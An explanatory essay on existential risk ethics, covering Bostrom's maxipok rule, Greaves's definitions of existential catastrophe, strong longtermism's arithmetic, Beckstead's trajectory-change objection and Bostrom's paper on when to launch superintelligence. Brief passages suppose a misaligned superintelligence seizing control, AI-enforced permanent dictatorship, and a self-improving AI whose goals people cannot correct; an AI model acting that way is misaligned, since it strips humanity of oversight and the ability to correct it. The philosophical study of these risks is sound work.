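# Maxipok, its critics, and grand challenges as a guide to the long-run future

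## What existential risk and the value of the future mean in this debate

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out early or that something else will permanently ruin its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the notion in 2002. The debate is about whether people who care about everyone who may ever live, including those living millions of years from now, should work only on preventing existential catastrophe. Bostrom comes close to saying they should. His rule of thumb, maxipok, is that whoever acts for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe. His critics reply that the futures in which humanity survives may differ greatly in how good they are, so other work might matter as much.

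Both sides evaluate actions in much the same way and take the far future very seriously. Some of their apparent disagreement arises because they do not always mean the same thing by "existential catastrophe".

### Expected value and strong longtermism

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a charity can fund one of two projects. The first will certainly save 80 lives. The second has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving nobody, so its expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 lives. The second project has the higher expected value, even though it will probably save nobody. People can use the same calculation to compare a tiny cut in the probability of extinction with a certain but modest improvement in how things go.

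Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give its best-known defence in *The case for strong longtermism*. They compare humanity to an imprudent teenager, whose choice of what to study matters most for its effect on the rest of the teenager's life and hardly at all for the enjoyment of the next few months.

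Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on one premise about the number of future lives and another about our influence on the future. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper gives the arithmetic for both. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, or ten million centuries, which at ten billion lives per century makes 10^17 lives. If humanity has even a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, the expected number of future lives is at least 10^14, or 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill then allow for space settlement and digital minds, and conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24.

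They estimate that spending $250 billion to strengthen healthcare systems against pandemics would lower the risk of extinction over the next hundred years by about 1 in 2.2 million. If the future holds 10^24 lives, that is around 200 million extra lives in expectation for each $100, compared with 0.025 lives per $100 from the best charities that help people now. The comparison depends heavily on the larger population figure. With 10^14 lives instead, the same spending yields about 0.018 lives per $100, slightly less than the near-term charities.

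None of this requires utilitarianism, the theory that we should always bring about the greatest total wellbeing. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, relies on the weaker moral claim that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. People who think that we have reason to make lives good but no reason to create good lives may see no great loss in extinction. They can still care whether the people who do exist later have terrible lives, and Greaves and MacAskill point out that steering the development of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could affect that.

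Whether the view also settles what we *ought* to do is a separate question. Greaves and MacAskill think it does, at least when an action has far better effects than the alternatives, requires little sacrifice from the agent and breaks no serious moral constraint. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen finds plausible grounds for denying that any sound argument leads from the view to a claim about what we ought to do, at least for the kinds of improvement to the future that Greaves and MacAskill focus on.

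Strong longtermism does not by itself determine whether to make the future longer or better. Choosing between them requires knowing what is lost in an existential catastrophe.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's earliest treatment, *Existential Risks* (2002), sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade would be horrific, but he classed it as "endurable" because humanity could recover from it. Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines such a catastrophe as an event that either brings Earth-originating intelligent life to an early end or drastically and permanently destroys its chances of developing in a desirable way. Most of the later literature uses this definition.

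This does not require human extinction. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi give two examples in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). In one, a totalitarian regime takes over the whole world and never falls. In the other, a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals differ from those people would want it to have, seizes control and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive much as we conserve giant pandas. Our species survives in both cases but loses almost everything its future might have contained.

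Human extinction is not always an existential catastrophe. Our descendants might evolve, or alter themselves with technology, until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom sees no reason to call that a catastrophe, and thinks it might even be very desirable. He therefore speaks of Earth-originating intelligent life, and uses "humanity" as shorthand for it. Whether extinction is a catastrophe also depends on when it happens. If civilisation flourishes for as long as physics allows and ends with the heat death of the universe, he counts that as a success.

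Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, each defined in terms of technological maturity. He uses that term to mean capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
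- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can put this right afterwards.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

An observer could in principle recognise extinction or stagnation without any view about ethics, but recognising flawed realisation requires a view about what makes a future valuable. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience. People who agree on every fact about such a future may still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

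### Greaves on the rival definitions

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) is the most careful study of the concept. Greaves starts with extinction, which is fairly clear once defined as the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. But a definition limited to extinction leaves out events that analysts of existential risk fear just as much. A nuclear war might leave a small population in subsistence conditions from which advanced civilisation never re-emerges. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

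One way to include these cases is to use extinction as a yardstick of badness and count any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But this gives odd results if we judge events by what actually happens. Suppose you help somebody across the road. The small delay changes which people meet and which children they have, and a century later one of the resulting people founds a permanent tyranny. Your help then counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves does not think this objection is decisive, since nobody could have foreseen the result and nothing follows about how to spend money. Still, it is a reason to use *expected* value instead.

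Her expected-value test compares two losses. Write E(V) for the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C(V) for its expected value on the supposition that event C happens, and E_X(V) for its expected value on the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × (E(V) − E_X(V)),

where α is some large fraction. Set the expected value of the future at 100 and the value after immediate extinction at 0. With α at 90%, an event must push expected value below 10 to qualify. With α at 50%, anything that pushes it below 50 will do. Greaves regards either figure as reasonable, and thinks the vagueness appropriate because the concept itself is vague.

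The meaning of "on the supposition that" is still unsettled. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world with the help of powerful AI. Nobody can ever overthrow it, but at first only its inner circle knows this. Later, the public finds out. If we simply update our probabilities on the news, expected value collapses then, and the discovery counts as the existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only revealed it.

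She reaches this verdict using counterfactual imaging, a device from decision theory. We ask what would be the case if the event happened, holding fixed whatever it could not cause, rather than what the event would be evidence for. Learning that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the discovery does no harm on this test. She also takes seriously an alternative that uses objective chances instead of anyone's evidence. On this alternative, the takeover lowers the objective chance of a good future, and the discovery does not lower it further. She hesitates because someone must then say which level of description, from chemistry to political science, those chances belong to.

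Most writers, including Bostrom, speak of "potential" rather than expected value. Greaves asks what potential could mean. If it is the value of the best future still possible, hardly anything destroys it. She describes a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of falling. The takeover looks like a paradigm of existential catastrophe, yet potential in this sense has not dropped, because the best future is still possible. If potential is instead how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the definition excludes disasters that consist in humanity failing to act well. She argues that the remaining option is to make potential depend on how likely the various futures are, which makes it expected value under another name.

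Greaves prefers to add a condition of permanence, so that an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently wipes out a large share of humanity's expected value. Without this condition, the definition could include a case where a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century and life then returns to normal. Greaves accepts that such an episode might be as bad as extinction, but she would exclude it because the realistic cases of existential catastrophe all lower the value of the whole future.

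### Why the choice of definition matters

Under a narrow definition, much of the future's value can be lost without an existential catastrophe. On the same scale, where the future is now worth 100 in expectation, a permanent world order might lower that value to 30. This 70% loss is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50%, but not if the threshold is 90% or only extinction counts. Someone who works only on preventing existential catastrophe has a reason to oppose this world order under the 50% definition but not the others, though it is equally bad under all three.

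At the other extreme, if any lasting loss of value counts as an existential catastrophe, however slight, then almost every way of improving the long-run future also prevents one. "Prevent existential catastrophe" then means something close to "do what is best", which is hard to deny but offers little help in choosing between projects.

The choice of benchmark also matters. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of a future worth 1,000 and will otherwise get nothing, so that expected value is again 100. An irreversible settlement then guarantees a future worth 80. This is a small part of what humanity could have achieved, so it looks like a flawed realisation by the wording of Bostrom's third class. But Greaves proposes expected value as the benchmark, and the settlement has reduced that by only a fifth, so on her proposal it is not an existential catastrophe.

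Greaves also discusses the opposite of an existential catastrophe, which Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested calling an "existential eucatastrophe". This is an event that raises expected value by about as much as the future is currently worth, or more. In the example just given, an event that secured the future worth 1,000 would qualify. If a great success is unlikely to begin with, achieving it can be a eucatastrophe even though failing to achieve it would lower expected value too little to be a catastrophe. Work towards such a success would then not count as existential risk reduction on her definition, though it might on one that measures losses from the best attainable future.

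One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that summarises MacAskill and Assadi's paper, suggested that most arrangements that could become permanent and keep us from the best outcomes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been. If so, those arrangements would themselves be existential catastrophes, and followers of Bostrom should already be doing much of the work the critics recommend.

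### Trajectory change and lock-in

A trajectory change is a lasting change in how well the future goes. Nick Beckstead, an early critic of Bostrom's position, uses the term broadly, so that averting an existential catastrophe counts as an extreme case. The dispute is about the other cases, where humanity avoids catastrophe either way but ends up with a better or worse future. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that reduces cultural and moral diversity and controls its citizens more tightly, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. A 5% loss is not drastic, but its total over millions of years could be enormous.

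A civilisation is in lock-in when it has entered a state, or is being drawn into one, that it is extremely unlikely ever to escape, whether that state is good or bad. If people had a constitution enforced by AI systems that could copy themselves exactly and check each copy against the original, the constitution might stay in force for as long as civilisation lasted. Because escape need only be extremely unlikely, not impossible, Greaves's dictatorship might reasonably count as lock-in despite its 1% chance of falling.

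## Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If all of that possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. The rest of that history may still follow a war that leaves survivors, but not one that kills everyone.

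The comparison assumes that the survivors would rebuild. If they never did, the war they survived would also be an existential catastrophe, a case of permanent stagnation, and the two wars would be much closer in badness.

Bostrom uses Parfit's comparison to explain what makes an existential catastrophe so bad. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show up on a graph of world population over the past century. An existential catastrophe might show up as a steep plunge, but for Bostrom the greater part of the loss is everything that would have come afterwards. We therefore cannot say how bad the catastrophe is until we estimate how much that future would have contained.

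### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the loss caused by delay in settling space. A technologically advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars, which now goes unused, to support huge numbers of people living happy lives, so each year of delay means that some of those lives never happen. He estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If the stars instead powered computers that simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

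Bostrom argues that utilitarians have a much stronger reason to reduce existential risk than to speed up technology. In utilitarian terms, settling our supercluster one second earlier would do more good than almost any charity could. But galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. A delay of that length would lose a tiny fraction of the future's potential value, while an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. By his reckoning, a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years in return for cutting existential risk by a single percentage point.

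Bostrom does not show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a spacefaring civilisation would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years. Raising the probability that it comes about by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years. If the civilisation would last several billion years, the figure rises in proportion. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by as little as one millionth of a percentage point.

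Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", and that they could replace the instruction to maximise expected utility with a simpler one, to minimise existential risk. This is the most forceful statement of the position in his papers on the subject, and he addressed it only to people who accept utilitarianism.

The phrase "astronomical waste", from Bostrom's title, has since shifted in meaning. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use it to support longtermism usually mean the loss from never settling space, or from settling it badly, rather than from settling it late.

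### How much there is to lose

In 2013 Bostrom set out three estimates of how large the future could be. His smallest covers only biological humans on Earth. If one billion people can live here sustainably for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, the total is 10^16 lives. Greaves and MacAskill reach ten times that total for an Earth-bound future because they assume ten billion lives per century.

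His next estimate covers biological humans throughout the reachable universe. He assumes that one planet for every thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years, and gets a total of 10^34 years of human life. He admits that these assumptions are debatable, but points out that the total would still be astronomical even if it were wrong by a factor of several thousand.

The largest estimate assumes that most future minds will run on computers. The futurist Robert Bradbury calculated that a star could power 10^42 computer operations per second. If a human brain performs 10^17 operations per second, one star could run 10^25 human minds at once. Over the five billion years that an average star lasts, that makes 5 × 10^34 years of experience, more than the previous estimate for all biological settlers combined. For the whole reachable universe, Bostrom's figure is 10^54 years,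 or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

He then asks what a very small reduction in existential risk would be worth, and chooses one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10^-2 and a millionth is 10^-6, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 10^-8, or one in a hundred million. On the Earth-only estimate the expected gain is

10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

A change in probability too small for anyone to notice is worth as much as saving 100 million people.

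This literature contains some arithmetic errors. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, uses the same inputs but gives a result of ten billion lives, which is a hundred times too many. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom also assumes a 1% chance that the estimate of 10^52 lives is correct and considers a risk reduction of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point. These inputs yield 10^30 lives, but he writes a hundred billion times a billion, which is only 10^20. Neither error changes his conclusion, and the second understates the benefit implied by his own assumptions.

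A more serious difficulty is that Bostrom treats 10^16, the number of lives the Earth *could* hold, as a minimum for the number we should *expect* to lose. Suppose humanity avoids the catastrophe but has only a one in a thousand chance of lasting the full billion years, and will otherwise die out early. The expected number of lives is then nearer 10^13, and the gain in the calculation shrinks from 100 million lives to 100,000. Bostrom can reply that he has left out space settlement and digital minds, and that even a slim chance of either would more than make up the difference. That is fair, but it makes his most cautious figure depend on the less cautious ones, and the philosopher David Thorstad has challenged those astronomical estimates.

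Bostrom says "one might argue" for two conclusions. The first is that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives for certain. The second is that the effect of saving a billion lives on existential risk, whether it raised or lowered the risk, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves.

### What the argument assumes

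Bostrom lists his moral assumptions before he makes these calculations. He assumes that people's lives usually have significant positive value, and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life of a given length and quality is worth the same no matter when someone lives it, and no matter whether that person already exists or will exist only if we act in a certain way. He describes this as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories, and does not try to show that it is correct.

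Bostrom argues that several of these assumptions can be weakened. Value need not consist only of pleasure or the satisfaction of desires, since someone who also values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty will still think an empty universe is a great waste. Nor does all value have to add up. Even if diversity is part of what makes a future good, and each extra billion people add less diversity than the last, the conclusion holds as long as some other significant part of the good keeps adding up.

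He also thinks the argument holds if future goods are discounted a little, but it fails if they are discounted much more. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, a steady stream of value lasting a billion years is worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted years of it. A one-percentage-point cut in existential risk then justifies a delay of about one year, instead of ten million. Economists often use rates above 1%, though mostly for reasons other than a belief that later lives matter less.

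The assumption that is hard to weaken is that it makes no difference whether a person already exists. On a "person-affecting" view, we should be concerned only with people who exist now or will exist anyway, and it is no loss if potential people never exist. Bostrom first supposes that nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement. Sudden extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people (the population when he wrote). He considers this a huge disaster, but one of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view should treat existential risk as very important without letting it dominate everything else.

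He then supposes there is at least a 1% chance of medical advances that let some people now alive reach that future. They might live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds. Whether this would be astronomically good for them depends on whether extra resources keep improving a life, and he notes that Bill Gates does not seem vastly happier than people with much less. If the benefits do keep growing, extinction again threatens people alive today with an astronomical loss, but so does old age. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh safety against speed, whereas someone who cares about total wellbeing should always choose safety when the two conflict.

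In the 2013 paper, Bostrom also looks for support outside utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Adams holds that we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project, which includes the search for knowledge, the hope for a more just society and the lives of our grandchildren. An existential catastrophe would end or cut short that project. We may also have duties as custodians to pass on what our ancestors left us. These views give us good reason to prevent existential catastrophe, but a person can be loyal to the human project and still deny that a one in a hundred million change in its prospects outweighs 100 million lives. Bostrom accepts that the priority of existential risk may vary greatly between moral theories.

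Bostrom also makes an argument that does not require settling on a theory of value. We may be badly confused about what is valuable, and the best futures may be ones we cannot yet imagine, so it makes sense to keep our options open until our descendants know more, cooperate better and have more power to act on what they learn. Even if a reliable genie granted humanity one wish for its future, we would be in danger, because we might all agree on a wish that turned out to be terrible. Extinction would close every option, so the argument favours preventing it. Survival alone is not enough, however, because Bostrom also wants the people who inherit these options to be inclined to use them wisely.

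### Maxipok and its qualifications

Bostrom first stated maxipok in 2002 as "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. His 2013 version uses the term "existential catastrophe" instead and restricts the rule to "impersonal" moral action, meaning action out of concern for humankind as a whole. In both papers he calls maxipok a rule of thumb and denies that it is "a principle of absolute validity", because there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe.

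One may ask how much those other ends can restrain the rule. In 2002 Bostrom imagined a country that insisted on developing a technology that would soon let lone psychopaths destroy the biosphere. If persuasion failed, he thought, other countries would have a responsibility to use force, and the need to save humankind would override the usual prohibition on violating national sovereignty. The Future of Humanity Institute gives a milder answer. It says reducing existential risk is a dominant priority, given certain widely shared moral assumptions and provided we use morally permissible methods. Asked whether we should help people in need today instead, it replies that we should perhaps do both.

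In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi attribute to Bostrom the principle that reducing existential risk should be the "sole priority" of altruists who care equally about all times. This fits what he told standard utilitarians in 2003 but is stronger than his position in 2013, when he called existential risk "a dominant consideration". The difference has little practical effect, since a consideration that outweighs the others by many orders of magnitude will nearly always determine what to do.

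Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, and anyone who accepts Bostrom's moral assumptions could simply maximise expected value instead. Bostrom defends the rule on the grounds that altruism is scarce. Few people want to help humanity as a whole, and those who do are easily drawn to projects that make them feel good but achieve little. He thought this temptation was especially strong with existential risk, because the goal is abstract and the risks have not yet made anyone suffer. In 2002 he complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks, and suggested that society give more credit to people who work on global safety.

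Markets and governments will provide too little protection from existential catastrophe because such protection is a public good. Everybody benefits from it, including people who contribute nothing, so everybody has a reason to leave the work to others. Bostrom adds that most of the beneficiaries have not been born, so even a world government acting for all its citizens would capture only a small share of the benefit. Future people would gladly pay us enormous sums to be more careful, but they have no way to do so. A rule that directs our limited altruism towards this problem could therefore do a lot of good even if it is only roughly right.

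Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bostrom points out that we can never rule out extinction. For example, a change in the state of empty space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might reach us at any moment and destroy everything. Since extinction is a possible outcome of every action, maximin implies that we should do whatever brings the most benefit if we are about to die, such as partying. Under maxipok, we should instead try to make the disaster less likely, which we can often do even when we cannot make it impossible.

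In 2002 Bostrom also called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule". To satisfice is to accept whatever is good enough instead of searching for the best. A follower of maxipok maximises the probability of an OK outcome but satisfices about which outcome that is, since any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe counts as OK.

Maxipok leaves open how to reduce existential risk. When Beckstead criticised his argument in 2013, Bostrom replied that whether to use direct or indirect means was a separate question. His 2002 recommendations included direct measures, such as more money for tracking asteroids and stockpiling antidotes, and indirect ones, such as supporting peace, international cooperation and the traditions that help democracies prosper. A charity that improves schools can therefore satisfy maxipok if better schools are the cheapest way to reduce existential risk.

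### Yudkowsky's argument from thresholds

Bostrom acknowledged in the same reply to Beckstead that maxipok is most useful if possible futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, argued in 2013 that they do. He held that the case for maxipok had always rested on the nature of the actual risks as well as the size of the future. In his view, these risks tend to have thresholds, where a small difference in what happens makes an enormous difference to the result.

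Parfit's comparison, applied to the seven billion people alive when Yudkowsky wrote, implies that killing the last thousand would be far worse than killing all the others, provided the thousand could recover. Yudkowsky worried mostly about AI, though. He thought an AI able to improve itself might rapidly become far more capable than humans, and that if its goals were wrong at that point, people would have no chance to correct them.

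Good outcomes might also have a threshold. In one proposal for giving an AI good goals, called "indirect normativity", designers specify a method for working out what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully, rather than writing down the right values themselves. An AI with a good enough method could find and fix its designers' mistakes. Improving the method further would then add little, but a method that fell slightly short might lose nearly everything. Yudkowsky therefore described the future as a pass-fail test, in which either somebody builds such an AI or some event first makes building one permanently impossible.

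Bostrom also concluded that once at least one project reduces existential risk by enough to outweigh every ordinary benefit, we can compare all projects by their effect on existential risk alone. If the future is pass-fail, this shortcut doesn't lead to worse choices.

Beckstead agreed that extinction has a threshold and that AI might have one too. But he thought other futures were also possible, including ones in which many groups hold power and settle things between them through markets or votes. In those futures, no single event would decide the outcome. People could end up with somewhat better or worse laws, or a somewhat more or less fair division of resources, and Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to expect these differences to disappear. Yudkowsky's defence of maxipok is therefore only as strong as the prediction that one event, probably the creation of one AI, will decide the outcome.

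### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Another objection is that arguments of this kind let tiny probabilities of enormous benefits determine what we should do. Suppose a stranger asks you to fund a scheme that has one chance in 10^30 of preventing human extinction. If 10^52 future lives are at stake, the scheme's expected value is 10^22 lives, which is ten trillion times better than spending the same money to save a billion people for certain. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such conclusions "fanaticism", and many regard it as a sign that the theory is flawed.

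In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom says theories that add up value face unresolved problems about infinite values and extremely small chances. He sets these problems aside without solving them, but one of his own examples involves a probability of 10^-20, so the problem of small chances arises in his argument.

A better reply for Bostrom is that the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. He reports that people who have studied the matter typically put existential risk this century at 10–20%, though he warns that such figures are largely guesswork. In one informal poll of experts on global catastrophes, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19%. The British government's Stern Review of climate change assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which comes to 9.5% over a century. People who buy fire insurance cannot consistently dismiss risks of this size as too small to matter.

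Very low estimates of a risk deserve some suspicion. Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth. There may be one chance in a thousand that their calculation contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the chance of disaster might be one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times what they calculated. Bostrom uses this kind of reasoning to argue that most of the danger may come from the chance that a reassuring analysis is wrong.

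The chance that any one person makes the difference may well be tiny. But on the Earth-only estimate of 10^16 lives, lowering the risk by one in ten million is as good as saving a billion people for certain. People already act on chances that small. Drivers put on a seat belt for a trip to the shops, although the chance that it will save them on that trip is well below one in a million. Ignoring all such chances would also make joint efforts harder. A million donors might together cut the risk by a percentage point, but each would cut it by only one in a hundred million, and so each would have an excuse to keep their money.

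The objection is therefore strong against the example with 10^-20 but much weaker against the case for spending more on preventing pandemics or nuclear war. But someone who accepts it can no longer rely on remote chances of enormous populations, and without them the expected value of reducing existential risk no longer outweighs everything else, as Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic example showed. Existential risk may still come first on smaller estimates of the future population, but we would have to compare projects to find out. The objection doesn't help Bostrom's critics much either, since trying to improve the institutions of the very distant future also has a small chance of success.

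### The timing of superintelligence for people now alive

More than two decades after he told utilitarians to put safety ahead of speed, Bostrom published a paper much more favourable to speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch superintelligent AI if we consider only the interests of people who already exist. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, because 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might find cures for ageing and disease.

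His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's today, about 0.07% a year, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

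(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%.

In practice we could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Waiting lowers the risk of disaster, but some people die in the meantime. The table shows how long it would be best to wait if safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Its last column applies a 3% discount rate, for people who value benefits less the later they come.

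| Risk of disaster if launched today | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years |

Bostrom adds that safety research might go fastest just after the technology is ready, when researchers can study the real system and not just its predecessors. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to develop the technology quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He also notes that the old and the sick gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy, who can wait longer. And he warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes.

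The mathematician Olle Häggström read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's own claims for the paper are more limited. The version he posted online opens with a note that he had planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of minimising existential risk as well, but left this out because of length. He adds that the best overall timing also depends on other important factors. In later discussion he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct.

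The paper is consistent with maxipok, which Bostrom always meant for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. But it shows how much ranking safety above speed depends on the assumption that people count whether or not they already exist. In the 2003 paper, removing one percentage point of existential risk was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the simplest version of the 2026 model, about 2.5% of people now alive die each year, so when the risk is already low, removing one more percentage point is worth a delay of only about five months.

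The same launch risk and rate of safety progress can justify very different delays. If a launch has a 20% risk of disaster today and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay for people now alive is eight months. When a billion years of future civilisation counts instead, as in the reconstruction of the 2003 argument, the best delay is about 160 years if nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. It falls to about 29 years if humanity also runs the Stern Review's 0.1% annual risk of extinction until the launch and a successful launch removes that risk.

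## The objection that surviving futures can differ greatly in value

Bostrom argued that preventing an existential catastrophe does far more good than helping people now or settling space sooner. In 2013 Beckstead pointed out that this comparison leaves out improving the values, laws or institutions that later generations inherit, which might make the future better for as long as it lasts. Bostrom had given no reason to rank such improvements below preventing catastrophe.

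Beckstead shared most of Bostrom's outlook. He agreed that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future, and he still thought research on particular existential risks was promising. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, quote his thesis that we should do what is best, in expectation, for the "general trajectory" along which our descendants develop. Preventing a catastrophe is one way to do that, but there may be others.

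### Beckstead's reconstruction of the argument

Beckstead pictures the world's development as a set of graphs that track wealth, happiness, science, technology and culture over time. A good deed may help people directly, as when a doctor cures a child's blindness. It may also speed up development, so that the graphs follow the same course a little earlier, or change the course itself, which Beckstead calls a trajectory change.

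Beckstead's examples show the difference between speeding history up and redirecting it. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so Edison mainly brought the benefits forward. But the particular men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different one, and it is now hard to change. Beckstead says much the same of the rise of Christianity and the writings of Karl Marx. All of these are recent by the standards of this debate, though, and his argument needs changes that last much longer.

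He set out Bostrom's argument in six steps:

1. The expected size of humanity's future influence is astronomically great.
2. If that influence is so great, the future has an astronomically high expected value.
3. If the future has such a high expected value, what matters most is that we maximise humanity's long-term potential.
4. We can expect some of our actions to reduce existential risk by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
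5. If what matters most is that we maximise humanity's potential, and some of our actions reduce existential risk by such an amount, then what it is best to do depends primarily on how our actions affect existential risk.
6. Therefore, what it is best to do depends primarily on how our actions affect existential risk.

Beckstead objects to step 5. Suppose a city's most important goal is to prevent road deaths, and lower speed limits would prevent some of them. Safer junctions might prevent more deaths for the same money, so the city shouldn't judge every scheme by its effect on speed. Similarly, humanity's potential may matter enormously, and reducing existential risk may protect some of it, but reducing that risk may not be the best way to increase it.

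Bostrom might answer that extinction is a much bigger problem than slightly worse social norms. Beckstead agrees that preventing extinction would be better than improving our norms enough to make the future one millionth better. But people almost always choose between small contributions rather than complete solutions, and what a contribution achieves depends on how hard the problem is and how many others are already working on it, as well as on its size.

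Even an improvement of one millionth is not obviously negligible. If extinction has a value of zero and humanity will probably survive anyway, making the future one millionth better is worth about as much as cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million. In 2013, Bostrom used a reduction one hundredth that size to show how much a tiny cut in risk was worth.

Beckstead therefore replaces the last three steps. His new step 4 is that we can expect some of our actions to change the world's trajectory by an amount that is not ridiculously small, and his new conclusion is that the best action depends primarily on how our actions affect that trajectory. Preventing an existential catastrophe is a trajectory change in his sense, so anyone who accepts the original step 4 must accept the new one. Beckstead thinks the revised argument is strictly more plausible than the original but admits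 it is less focused.

One objection is that future people can reform bad institutions themselves, and will know more than we do about how. Beckstead accepts this as a general presumption but sees two kinds of exception. If values or norms change, later generations may not agree that there is a problem. A convention may also become so entrenched that replacing it isn't worth the effort. The QWERTY keyboard is a small-scale example. It suited early typewriters and stayed because so many people had learned to use it.

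Beckstead also thought his argument favoured broad efforts, such as improving education, science and political systems, over attempts to prevent specific disasters. Many trajectory changes are impossible to foresee. Nobody could have predicted, for example, how the life of Jesus would affect the next two thousand years. The worse we are at predicting something, the less our plans should depend on specific predictions about it. This is sensible advice, but if nobody can foresee the lasting effects of a school reform, it is also hard to know whether those effects will be good. Beckstead conceded that the link between ordinary good works and lasting improvements is speculative, and he claimed only that people who want to shape the far future should take broad approaches more seriously.

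### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead emailed his argument to Bostrom before publishing it, and Bostrom began his reply by objecting to the method. He wrote that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it becomes something like "do what is best". A philosopher could rest there, "having achieved perfect sterility", but getting something useful requires looking at the world and not just at concepts.

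The complaint is fair as a warning, but Beckstead's principle still implies that people should choose projects for their lasting effects rather than for the good they do this year, which is already more than most donors would accept. It does not specify which lasting effects to aim for.

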